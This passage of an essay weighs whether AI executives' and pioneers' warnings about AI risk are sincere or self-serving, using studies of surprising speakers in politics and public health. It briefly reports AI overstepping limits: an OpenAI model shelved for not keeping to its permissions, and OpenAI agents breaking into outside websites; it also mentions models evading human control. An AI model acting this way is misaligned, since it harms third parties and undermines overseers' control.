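A company's private lobbying may be more revealing. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It was similar to another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. A company that hoped to burden its rivals would probably want the stronger bill. The leak therefore counts somewhat against Erickson's theory, though it supports a different suspicion, that Anthropic wants credit for demanding regulation but would prefer not to have too much of it.

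Another theory is that AI companies want to slow down because they have spent huge sums on a race that none of them can win, a suspicion mentioned in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. If so, it would be in an executive's interest to call for a law that slowed every company down, but not to act before there was one, because a company would lose by slowing down alone.

### Alexander's reply

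The blogger Scott Alexander answered all three accounts in October 2026 on Astral Codex Ten. He considers them "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

His first reason is that experts with no stake in the big AI companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of AI researchers, the warnings of Hinton and Bengio, and former employees who gave up money or careers to speak out. He also mentions Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, and says he isn't worried. If fear were good for business, LeCun would have the same reason to spread it.

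This is a strong objection to the view that the industry invented the danger, because commercial motives aren't needed to explain a belief that is equally common among people without them. But it doesn't show why a particular executive states the belief in public, or what he gains by doing so. It also makes his testimony less important, since a listener who wants to know whether disinterested experts are worried can ask them directly.

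Alexander's second reason is that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote:

- Amodei took part in a long written debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he worried in an interview that an arms race would lead companies to neglect safety.
- Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.
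- Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had any business in the field.

The early warnings are hard to explain as opportunism. Amodei's is the most convincing, since he could not have known in 2013 that he would one day run an AI company. Altman founded one within a year of his warning, so a sceptic could say that he gave it with the company in mind. Later statements are weaker evidence of sincerity. According to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, both men signed a declaration in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but by then both had products to sell.

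Altman's critics could also quote the hope he expressed in his post that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". If he later came to see OpenAI as one of the good guys, a law he sincerely supported would also serve his company's interest.

The third reason is that these corporate plots would be "incredibly dumb" if they were real. There is a good case for this. Tobacco companies denied for decades that cigarettes were dangerous, because they expected the truth to bring lawsuits, regulation and fewer customers. An AI company that wants to look powerful can publish a test result or demonstrate its product without frightening anyone. A company that wants helpful rules takes a large risk by asking legislators for a regulator that can halt its work, because it can't control what they write. Talk of extinction has not even pleased the government, since President Trump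 dismissed it as a hoax that would help China.

Businesses sometimes follow bad strategies, so this argument can't prove that nobody tried a bad one. It also doesn't answer Serazio, who thinks the warnings help sales whether or not anyone planned them. But it matters more than the other two reasons to a listener deciding how much weight to give an executive. Warnings are reluctant testimony if they really are bad for business, but not if they help it, even when they are sincere.

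Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage employees from discussing existential risk, and that some of the most worried resign so that they can talk. A company that used fear as marketing would surely encourage them to speak. This is a fair objection to the crudest version of the claim that the warnings are advertising. But a company might welcome warnings from a chief executive who then explains why it is the right company to handle the danger, while still discouraging them from an engineer who says that it should stop.

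### Sincere beliefs that pay

Much of this argument is about whether executives mean what they say. Sincere warnings could still be profitable, and the profit could even explain why people who believe them run AI companies.

Suppose that 100 researchers sincerely disagree about AI. Ten think it will soon become powerful enough to transform the world or destroy it, and the rest expect a useful but ordinary technology. Investors deciding whether to spend billions on AI will tend to back one of the ten, because only their view of the future would justify the expense. Talented engineers may prefer to work for them too. After a few years, most of the leading companies will have chief executives who are sincerely frightened of AI and who succeeded partly because of the belief that frightens them.

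Their early warnings are therefore good evidence against reporting bias, since Amodei had no company to protect in 2013, but not against knowledge bias. Someone who has expected a danger for 13 years may see signs of it in every new model, as a lifelong opponent of AI might.

The evidence that Amodei has long been sincere is also evidence that he is not a convert, so he doesn't have whatever advantage converts have. People who know his history already expect his warnings, so they would have to look at his actions to learn something new from him.

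### What the companies gave up

When a company gives up sales or part of its lead over competitors, that is better evidence of concern than an executive's words, especially if the loss is large, outsiders can verify it, and nothing else explains it. AI companies made several relevant decisions in 2026.

| Decision | Cost to the company | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | None in lost business; it avoided a possible future cost | Both versions of the policy |
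| Anthropic restricts access to Mythos (spring) | Sales and part of its lead | That the model was not on general sale |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models (September) | Time and part of its lead | Very little beyond the company's statements |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Sales from a planned product | That the model did not appear |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (November) | At least six weeks | A related disclosure in its share prospectus |

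Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it revised the policy and, Semafor reported, would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This is the clearest evidence for the critics' view, because Anthropic kept warning about the danger while withdrawing the promise that might have required the greatest sacrifice. But a company that cared only about its image would have had reason to keep a flattering promise and ignore it when the time came. Anthropic dropped the pledge publicly, accepting criticism to be accurate about what it would do. The change suggests that it was unwilling to make a large sacrifice alone, and perhaps also that it was fairly honest about this.

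OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost it much more than a speech would have. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had planned to release the model in October but found in internal tests that it did not reliably keep to what it had permission to do. Outsiders could see that the model had not appeared, but they had to rely on press reports for the planned date and the reason. A company with no interest in the fate of humanity might have done the same, just as a carmaker that discovers faulty brakes will delay a new model to avoid lawsuits. The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI thought this model was unreliable, but weak evidence that its executives fear extinction.

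Self-interest could also explain the training pause. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into outside websites and interacted with American government sites in unexpected ways, so the company had urgent practical and political reasons to stop and improve its controls. When the Associated Press asked about its motives, a spokesperson cited the pause. That was a reasonable answer, but it also shows the company could use the pause to defend its reputation.

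Anthropic's delay in November is the hardest to judge. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in building a model, from November to January. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be about half of it. But smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to security and safety work and postponed the general release of some models, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

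A software engineer objects in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, but he reports one partial check. In October, before selling shares to the public, the company disclosed in its prospectus that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. A false statement there could have brought legal trouble, so he accepts that there was a real delay. The disclosure appeared among the risks to investors, next to a warning that safety measures might slow the company down relative to competitors. Anthropic was therefore telling prospective investors that caution could cost them money, which is closer to reluctant testimony than anything in the essay.

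When the essay appeared, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, the shares rose by 15.9% in a day. Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced many funds to buy the shares whatever they thought of Amodei. The rise therefore doesn't show that the delay paid for itself, because we don't know what investors would have paid without the essay, but it does make it harder to argue that they considered the delay a serious loss.

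People who share Amodei's fears were mostly unimpressed. Anthropic also promised that after training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it to help build better ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model to estimate the effect if all AI companies did this. The estimated delay to superintelligence was 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait, because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing down from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the proposals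 a step in the right direction but wants a pause as soon as possible, then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

These critics ask why Amodei runs an AI company if he thinks AI could end humanity. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, asks the same question from the opposite side. A sacrifice that would be impressive from someone worried about a few lawsuits looks small when the worry is extinction. Amodei answers that stopping would let authoritarian states build AI first, and that developers can make it safe if they take enough care. Someone who sincerely believed this would give up a little of his lead and keep the rest, but so would someone who wanted the lead and a reputation for caution, so an audience can't tell from a six-week delay which of the two it is listening to.

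Outside inspectors could at least establish what a company had done. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, a finding that a company calling for a slowdown would be unlikely to choose to publicise. An evaluator with the same access could confirm when a training run had begun.

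### Advertisements that admit a fault

Advertising researchers have studied whether a seller can profit by criticising his own product. *Two-Sided Advertising* (Eisend, 2006) combined the results of many experiments and found that advertisements admitting a drawback generally made the advertiser more credible than those mentioning only benefits. The results depended on how much negative information the advertisements contained and how important it was, so a seller does best to admit a drawback that customers can forgive.

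A seller who admits a fault benefits even more if the fault implies a virtue. For example, an ice cream maker who admits that his product is fattening also suggests that it is rich and creamy. Serazio's argument has the same form, since a model dangerous enough to break into a bank's computers must be good at programming.

*Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (Steinhart, Carmon and Trope, 2013) found that even serious warnings can help a seller if enough time passes. The researchers showed smokers a cigarette advertisement with or without a health warning. The warning reduced purchases among smokers who expected to receive the cigarettes the next day, but increased them among those who expected to wait months. They argue that side effects seem less important when the product is a long way off, while the seller still seems trustworthy for having mentioned them. A company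 that warned about AI in 2023 might have won some customers this way by 2026.

AI differs from cigarettes in who suffers the harm. A smoker can avoid most of the risk by not smoking, but a law firm that refuses to buy Claude is no safer from a catastrophe, because other customers will buy it and Anthropic will go on building new models. The warning gives the firm almost no reason to refuse, so it could cost Anthropic even fewer sales than a health warning costs a cigarette maker. People who take the warning seriously would be more likely to respond as voters and support restrictions that apply to everyone. The advertising experiments measured what people thought of a product and whether they would buy it, so they cannot show how much that political response might hurt Anthropic.

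The smokers also already knew that cigarettes cause disease, so the warning only reminded them. Amodei's listeners, by contrast, are still trying to decide whether AI could wipe out humanity. He might persuade them that he is honest, and sell them his product, without making them more afraid of AI. Higher sales after a warning would suggest that it worked as an advertisement, but would not show that people believed it.

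### What suspicious listeners conclude

Research on suspicion suggests that people who hear a warning described as fear-based marketing may suspend judgment rather than conclude that there is no danger. People usually assume that others mean what they say, and do so too readily even when a writer had no choice about which side to argue. In *Effects of Suspicion on Attributional Thinking and the Correspondence Bias*, Fein (1996) found that participants were less likely to make this assumption when they suspected an ulterior motive, such as a wish to please someone. They kept several explanations in mind instead.

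If people treat executives in the same way, Altman's remark would have led them to disregard Anthropic's restrictions as evidence of how dangerous Mythos was, rather than convincing them that it was harmless. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of serious danger before the announcement would still think so afterwards.

Suspicion might also lead him to look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Olson reports that Mythos found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, and security experts can confirm a flaw without trusting Anthropic. He can't check a prediction about superintelligence this way, so suspicion should weaken warnings about extinction more than warnings about hacking.

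Fein's participants were judging what another person really thought, and nothing depended on their answer. A voter who can't decide whether an executive is sincere still has to either act on the warning or ignore it. He is unlikely to write to his representative about a danger he hasn't made up his mind about. His doubt could be as damaging as disbelief to a law that needs public support.

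## Whether surprising speakers change opinions and behaviour outside the laboratory

In most of the experiments described so far, students read a few paragraphs by an invented speaker, rated him minutes later, and lost nothing if they judged him wrongly. Voters, however, often have to act on advice from people whose motives they cannot check. Other researchers have studied real newspapers, well-known politicians and, in one case, actual vaccinations. The effects they found are mostly small, and a few were the opposite of what was intended.

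### Newspapers that endorse the other side

Many American newspapers endorse a candidate before a presidential election. When a left-leaning paper endorses the Democrat, its readers learn little about the candidate, because the paper would have endorsed almost any Democrat. Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, tested whether readers take this into account.

The main difficulty is that people choose newspapers they already agree with. Before the New York Times endorsed Al Gore in 2000, 75% of its readers already supported him, so their support afterwards does not show that the endorsement persuaded them. Chiang and Knight used a survey from the months before the 2000 and 2004 elections, in which hundreds of different people were interviewed each day and asked which newspaper they read most often. They compared people interviewed after their paper's endorsement with readers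 of the same paper interviewed earlier, and allowed for daily changes in national opinion. An earlier version of the study with the same title (Knight and Chiang, 2008) covers 32,014 people, 12% of whom were interviewed after the endorsement.

To decide how surprising each endorsement was, they estimated the paper's chance of backing the Democrat from its ownership and its readers' earlier preferences. In their model, a paper receives private information about the candidates and backs the Democrat if the information is favourable enough. A left-leaning paper sets a low threshold and a right-leaning one a high threshold. Readers see only the endorsement, so they have to work out how good the information must have been:

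credibility = φ(p) ÷ P

Credibility is φ(p) ÷ P, where P is the chance that the paper would make the endorsement it made, p is its threshold, and φ(p) is the height of the standard bell curve at p. The New York Times had a 90% chance of backing Gore, so its credibility was 0.175 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.19. The Denver Post had a 35% chance, so its credibility was 0.370 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.06. Knight and Chiang estimated that each unit of credibility moved 2.9% of readers, so the Times would have moved about half a per cent of its readers and the Post about 3%.

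| Newspaper in 2000 | Chance of endorsing Gore | Actual endorsement | Estimated share of readers who switched to the endorsed candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 90% | Gore | 0.5% |
| Dallas Morning News | 17% | Bush | 0.9% |
| Washington Post | 54% | Gore | 2.1% |
| Chicago Sun-Times | 58% | Bush | 2.7% |
| Denver Post | 35% | Gore | 3.1% |

The last column makes the pattern look better established than it is. Knight and Chiang did not measure the change at each newspaper separately. They multiplied a single estimate by each newspaper's credibility, so any estimate above zero would have given surprising endorsements larger effects. The estimate also has a wide margin of error, so the Denver Post could have moved anywhere from about 0.4% to 5.8% of its readers.

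A better test is a version of the analysis that adds a fixed effect, the same for every endorsement no matter how predictable it was. If readers did not care about a paper's leaning, this fixed effect should have explained the results. It was slightly negative and not statistically significant, while the effect of credibility remained significant.

The effect of credibility was stronger when Knight and Chiang looked only at moderate readers. This counts against another possible explanation for why predictable endorsements failed, which is that strongly partisan papers have few readers left to persuade. But the effect was weaker when they allowed for the possibility that each paper's readers were already drifting towards a candidate. It was no longer reliable when they judged a paper's leaning by everyone in its area instead of by its readers, or when they looked at the 2000 election alone.

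The surprising endorsements shifted voting intention, which is close to support for action. The survey did not measure whether readers trusted their paper more, so the endorsements may have worked partly because people talked about them. They were also only mildly surprising. The Denver Post had about a one-in-three chance of backing Gore, and the Chicago Sun-Times was only slightly more likely to back Gore than Bush.

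### Politicians who contradict their own party

Unlike an endorsement, the claim that Barack Obama's health care reform would create "death panels" was either true or false. In the summer of 2009 Sarah Palin, a former Republican candidate for vice president, claimed that officials would judge whether patients were productive enough to deserve care. The plan actually proposed paying doctors to advise patients about end-of-life care. In an August 2009 poll, 30% of Americans believed the claim and 20% were unsure. In a different poll in July 2010, after the reform had become law, the figures were 33% and 22%.

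*Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky 2015) reports two experiments from 2010 that measured belief in the death panel rumour. Participants read about the rumour in a news article, and Berinsky varied whether the article corrected it and who made the correction. The uncorrected version, reprinted in *Appendices for Rumors and Health Care Reform*, had the headline "Health Care Reform: Will There Be Death Panels?" When a Republican, whose party stood to gain from the rumour, called it false, both Republicans and Democrats became more willing to reject it. Berinsky uses Calvert's model of the biased adviser to explain why such a speaker can be especially informative.

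But anyone who corrects a rumour usually has to repeat it, and people tend to take a familiar claim for a true one. Berinsky found that participants believed the rumour more if he merely asked them to repeat it to themselves. This effect lasted for weeks, and it also appeared when the rumour came with a strong correction. He compares this with an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, in which people read a flyer listing myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Those tested straight afterwards made almost no mistakes. Others, tested half an hour later, were more likely to take myths for facts than facts for myths, and they were less willing to have the vaccine. If people forget who made a correction sooner than they forget the rumour, a surprising speaker's advantage will shrink with time.

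Corrections without a surprising speaker had already produced uneven results. Washington Monthly's *Death Panels and the Challenges of Correcting Political Misperceptions* (2013) summarises an experiment in which some participants read an article that also refuted Palin's claim. The refutation worked on people who disliked her and on admirers who knew little about politics, but it backfired among admirers who knew a lot about politics. A Republican might have persuaded those admirers, but the experiment did not test this.

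Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, compared corrections from different partisan sources in a survey experiment. According to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, people of either party were more likely to believe facts about the climate when a Republican stated them, and Republicans corrected misinformation better than scientists did. In the courtroom-style experiments on reluctant testimony, by contrast, reluctant witnesses did no better than neutral ones. The results may differ because part of the audience takes scientists for Democrats rather than neutral sources. Scruggs remarks that partisanship increasingly affects how credible people find scientists.

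A Republican who contradicts his party may also persuade Republican readers more than a scientist does because they are loyal to a fellow Republican, and not because he surprised them. Loyalty can't explain why Democrats believed him, but most of them already accepted what he said about the climate or the death panels. To separate the effects of surprise and loyalty, researchers would need to have speakers from both parties argue for and against their own party's position on several issues, and test the arguments on readers from both parties.

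There is also evidence against a general advantage for surprising speakers. In *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions*, Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues (2021) concluded that both kinds of message have limited effects on false beliefs about science. They also point out that many studies of climate messages fail to isolate the effect of telling people that scientists agree. This matters for studies of Republican speakers because a reader who hears from a Republican that scientists agree may be responding to the scientists' agreement rather than to the speaker's party.

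Republicans who speak up about climate change are rare, perhaps because they can lose their seats for it. Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?*, give the example of Bob Inglis, a congressman from South Carolina who called for action on climate change and lost his party's primary in 2010. The risk helps keep such statements surprising. If Republicans could make them safely, many more would, and readers would learn less from each one.

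Combs and Keller (2010) tested whether people came to trust the politician himself, which none of these studies shows. In three experiments, a candidate either praised an opponent or did something more usual, such as attacking the opponent or praising himself. Participants trusted the candidate more when he praised his opponent and were more willing to consider voting for him, whichever party they supported. In later experiments, Cavazza also found that candidates seemed more trustworthy, though not more competent, when they complimented a rival.

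These experiments changed voters' trust in the candidate and their support for him, but not their beliefs about the world, because he made no claim that they had to accept or reject. The results also weaken the idea that he was acting against his interest. If praising a rival wins votes, an ambitious candidate should do it often, and voters who noticed this would presumably stop being impressed.

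### A vaccine advertisement with Donald Trump

The most ambitious test measured what people did. By October 2021, 91% of Democrats but 62% of Republicans had received a COVID-19 vaccine. For *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023) made a 27-second advertisement about former president Donald Trump's support for vaccination. In one of its four clips, he recommended the vaccine in an interview on Fox News, whose presenters had often been sceptical of the vaccines. Two others came from a local Fox station in Utah, and the last was a social media post by his daughter Ivanka.

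The researchers chose 2,168 counties where fewer than half the residents were fully vaccinated, and randomly assigned 1,083 of them to receive the advertisement on YouTube. It ran for 18 days and appeared 11.6 million times, reaching about six million people. Viewers could skip it after five seconds, so the news that Trump was urging all Americans to get vaccinated came in the first three seconds. In the average county, 41% of showings lasted at least ten seconds and 12% ran to the end.

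Larsen and colleagues then compared official vaccination records from the counties that had received the campaign with records from those that had not. They estimated that the campaign led to an average of 103 extra first doses per treated county, or about 104,000 in all. They had spent about $96,000 in the counties with usable records, so each extra dose cost less than a dollar. By comparison, a Swedish trial that paid people to get vaccinated spent about $24 per dose.

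These figures are very uncertain. The standard error was 79 doses, so a conventional 95% range runs from a loss of about 52 doses per county to a gain of about 257. The result was significant only at the 10% level and only in a one-tailed test, which tests only for a gain. At the low end of the researchers' own 90% range, an extra dose would have cost about $59. When they measured the share of residents vaccinated and gave larger counties more weight, the effect was not significant even by this lenient standard.

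Larsen and colleagues defend the one-tailed test on the ground that the advertisement could hardly have deterred someone who would otherwise have been vaccinated. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, give some reason to doubt this. In October 2020, before there was a vaccine, they asked 14,946 Americans whether they would take one if it became available. Saying that Trump had endorsed it lowered the share who said yes by 9.2 percentage points on average. It made Democrats less willing and strong Republicans more willing. A year later there were few unvaccinated Democrats left to deter, so Larsen and colleagues are probably right that any loss was small, but they could not rule it out.

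The estimated gain is also rather large for such a short advertisement, at about 1.7% of the people who saw it, or more than 3% of the unvaccinated viewers if half of all viewers had already had a dose. Larsen and colleagues mention a review of 40 field experiments on political campaigning that found an average effect of zero. The true effect was therefore probably smaller than their best estimate, but even an effect a quarter of that size would have been cheap, at about $4 a dose.

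Even if the advertisement worked, surprise may not have been the reason, because the comparison counties saw no advertisement rather than the same message from someone else. The researchers acknowledge this and add that they may simply have made a good advertisement. Their survey also suggests that unvaccinated Republicans may have followed Trump because he was their leader. About 40% of them had a great deal of confidence in his advice on the vaccine, compared with 23% for their own doctor and 11% for the scientific community. However, counties with fewer Trump voters seemed to respond more, which is evidence against this explanation, although that difference was also uncertain.

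It isn't clear that Trump was speaking against his interest, or that viewers would have thought so. His administration had funded the vaccines' rapid development, and a caption on one of the clips mentioned that programme's success, so he was partly claiming credit. But crowds of his supporters booed when he endorsed the vaccine at events that autumn.

Surveys of people's intentions disagree. Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, showed 387 unvaccinated Trump voters a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine, a video of a public health expert giving facts, or neither. The ratio of people who intended to get vaccinated to people who did not was 1.85 times as high after the Trump video as in the group that saw neither, with a likely range of 1.01 to 3.40. After the expert's video it was 1.14 times as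 high, with a likely range of 0.61 to 2.12, so that difference could easily have been chance. The two ranges overlap so much that the experiment is weak evidence that Trump did better than the expert.

Baxter-King and colleagues found nearly the reverse among Americans in general. In October 2020 an endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised intentions to get vaccinated by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. When Trump and Fauci endorsed the vaccine together, Trump's negative effect disappeared. By spring 2021 no endorser raised intentions among the 7,249 respondents who were still unvaccinated. Endorsements by Joe Biden and Barack Obama lowered them by about 10 points, even though both men were expected to recommend the vaccine. People who had held out that long were unusual, so the change doesn't show that the public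 as a whole had turned against endorsements.

Some of the plain factual messages that Baxter-King and colleagues tested did better. One about an expected winter surge and the value of boosters raised people's intention to get a booster by more than eight points, with similar gains in both parties. Other factual messages had little effect, but none divided the parties as Trump had.

### How far the results apply to warnings about AI

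Most of these studies used speakers whose expected position was obvious. Most Americans can guess what a Republican senator thinks of Obama's health care reform, but they can infer much less about someone's view of the dangers of AI from the title "computer scientist". Warnings by AI pioneers and executives should therefore surprise the public less than these corrections did, unless reporters explain the speaker's background.

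The issues were also familiar, and some had a settled answer. Anyone could read the health care plan, and by 2021 millions of people had taken the vaccines. In such cases a surprising speaker only has to persuade people to accept something that others can confirm. Hinton and Amodei are making forecasts, which nobody can check in this way. Their standing may count for more because readers have little else to go on, but readers can also put off making up their minds, which is harder with an election or a vaccine.

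Climate change is the closest comparison to AI risk, because in both cases the surprising speaker says a danger is real. The Republicans who corrected the death panels rumour were reassuring people, and so was Trump when he recommended the vaccine. But a Republican who speaks about the climate can point to a broad scientific consensus, while Hinton faces disagreement from LeCun, an equally distinguished colleague who isn't worried.

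Like these politicians, an AI pioneer such as Hinton belongs to a recognisable group that has reasons to deny what he says, and its members may listen to him when they would ignore an outsider. Any such advantage should be strongest among engineers and investors, who see him as one of their own. The general public has no such loyalty to him, though few people dislike him enough to do the opposite of what he says, as some Democrats apparently did with Trump. A Republican politician who warned about AI after Trump had dismissed the danger as a hoax would fit these studies better than Hinton does.

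AI executives are harder to compare with the speakers in these studies. The Republicans in Berinsky's experiments spoke against one obvious interest, whereas Amodei's interest is mixed because his warning could frighten customers away or impress them. Trump's vaccine endorsement is a better comparison, because it too could be seen as either against his interest or self-promotion. Its effects were weak and inconsistent, and depended on the audience. An executive's warning will probably have similarly mixed results, whatever the studies of people who clearly spoke against their own interest suggest.

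Effects on behaviour are the least likely to carry over to AI risk. Someone persuaded by Trump could get a free vaccine at a pharmacy that week, and a reader persuaded by a newspaper's endorsement could vote for the candidate. Someone persuaded by Hinton that AI companies need a regulator can't do much about it alone. The endorsement study is relevant when AI is on the ballot, as in the measures on data centres, but its largest estimates were that an endorsement persuaded about 3% of a paper's readers.

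Berinsky's finding about repetition may apply to AI more directly, because it doesn't depend on who is speaking. Each new warning from Hinton is less surprising than the last, so it should add less to his credibility. But it also makes the claim that AI could wipe out humanity more familiar, which could lead more people to believe it. His critics may also strengthen belief in the claim, because they have to repeat it to deny it.

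## How far this explains the impact of the deep-learning pioneers

In the spring of 2023, two of the founders of deep learning began to warn the public about it. Both were famous scientists who had changed their minds, and one had just left a job at Google. Millions of people had also recently tried ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. Any of these facts could explain why the warnings attracted so much attention, but only the changes of mind and the departure from Google relate to speaking against expectation.

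### What Hinton and Bengio changed their minds about

Hinton had never thought AI was harmless. The New Yorker reported in 2015 that he had told the philosopher Nick Bostrom he expected political systems to use it to terrorise people. He carried on with his research because, he said, the prospect of discovery was too sweet. He also thought there was plenty of time, and guessed that human-level AI would arrive no sooner than 2070. In May 2023 he told the New York Times that he used to think it was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did.

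He says two things changed his mind. A Google language model could explain why a joke was funny, which he had treated as a test of real understanding. He also came to think that digital systems have an advantage over brains. Thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and share it immediately, while people have to pass on what they know slowly, through speech and writing.

Bengio had campaigned against autonomous weapons, but he too thought machines cleverer than people were a long way off. In a TED talk quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said that "we thought AI would happen in decades or centuries" but that it might now take only a few years. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Two months later he told the BBC that he felt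 lost over his life's work.

Both men had mainly revised a forecast, and the experiments on politicians suggest that audiences forgive this more easily than a broken moral commitment. But they are less complete converts than Mark Lynas, because neither had campaigned for the view that AI was safe. Hinton's warning would be less surprising to a reader who knew what he said in 2015 than to one who had seen only the 2023 headlines.

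Hinton and Bengio gave up different things. Hinton was 75 when he left Google to speak freely. He said that he was old enough to retire and that Google had acted very responsibly. He had not signed the March letter because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies while he still had the job. This suggests that his position had kept him quiet, although a man of 75 gives up less by resigning than a man of 40. Bengio kept his post as a professor in Montreal, but he risked his standing among colleagues and his pride in the work that had made him famous.

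Neither man has softened his warnings since. In September 2026 Hinton told BBC Newsnight that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem an unreasonable estimate, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Bengio, who now chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Canada's House of Commons in March that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon", according to International Business Times.

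Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, disagrees about the danger, but he doesn't expect human-level AI to take centuries. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a post from October 2024 in which he recalled saying that it "will take several years if not a decade". Someone who hears from all three will therefore hear more disagreement about the danger than about whether the technology will arrive in their children's lifetime.

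### Five explanations and what each predicts

The possible reasons for the pioneers' impact overlap, and all of them could be partly right. They do lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What one should observe if it is right |
|---|---|
| Reversal | The same warning persuades people more when they learn that the speaker changed his mind. An equally eminent scientist who has always worried persuades them less. |
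| Apparent cost | Hinton, who left a job, persuades people more than Bengio, who kept his. Readers who learn that Hinton was ready to retire are less impressed. |
| Expertise and prizes | Any equally eminent scientist does as well, whether or not he changed his mind. Hinton persuades more people after his Nobel Prize in 2024, and LeCun's reassurance offsets much of the effect. |
| News value | Coverage jumps after an event such as a resignation and then fades. Attention rises much more than belief. |
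| Timing after ChatGPT | Concern rises even among people who have never heard of the pioneers. Scientists who had warned for years get a better hearing at the same time. |

People who cite the pioneers usually mention their expertise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that we should take the warnings seriously because so many leading experts, many of them independent of industry, have signed a statement on extinction. This argument depends on the signatories' knowledge and independence, and would be just as strong if none of them had ever changed their minds. However, people don't always know what persuaded them, and an academic may prefer to cite credentials even if the story of Hinton's resignation first got their attention.

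### Scientists who had warned for years

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is the obvious comparison for the first explanation. In the 1995 first edition of the standard textbook on AI, he and his co-author asked what would happen if the field succeeded. He warned about uncontrollable AI in a newspaper article with Stephen Hawking in 2014 and in a book in 2019, and the BBC broadcast his Reith Lectures on the subject in 2021. The public could have heard an eminent insider's warning well before 2023, but none of these is remembered the way Hinton's resignation is.

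Russell's arguments were probably not the problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts who read short texts about AI safety rated an excerpt by Russell the most favourably. The excerpt dealt with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. After reading the texts, the experts were slightly more concerned about AI risk, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

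The reversal explanation predicts this difference in fame, but Russell also lacked a Turing Award, had not invented the methods behind ChatGPT, and spoke for years before most people had used a chatbot. A fairer test would compare his own coverage in 2021 and 2023. If newspapers quoted him far more often in 2023, reversal can't be the reason, because he had not changed his position. Counting the stories that quoted Russell, Hinton and Bengio in each year would show how much of the pioneers' coverage was due to the timing rather than to the men themselves.

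Journalists had professional reasons to prefer Hinton. His resignation gave them an event to report, and a founder who regrets his life's work makes a better story than a professor who repeats the argument of his last book. Some signatories of the March 2023 letter expected publicity for a similar reason. *Why They're Worried* (2023) quotes one of them, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who thought the letter could have a public impact "given the main signatories", referring to their fame rather than to any change of mind.

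By September 2026, even a warning from the pioneers needed a new event to make news. In the headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, the younger researcher's warning is the news and the famous scientists confirm it. Hinton and Bengio seem to have become authorities whom reporters consult about other people's warnings. They can fill that role without surprising anyone, as long as readers know their names.

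### Whether the public moved

Public concern about AI rose in 2023. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023.

Hinton resigned during those eight months, but the same period included the spread of ChatGPT, the release of the more powerful GPT-4, the open letter and much coverage of cheating students and threatened jobs. Pew also asked about daily life, not extinction. Its figure then barely changed and was 50% in 2025, although Hinton kept warning and won a Nobel Prize in October 2024. If his prestige had been driving public concern, one might have expected concern to rise again after the prize.

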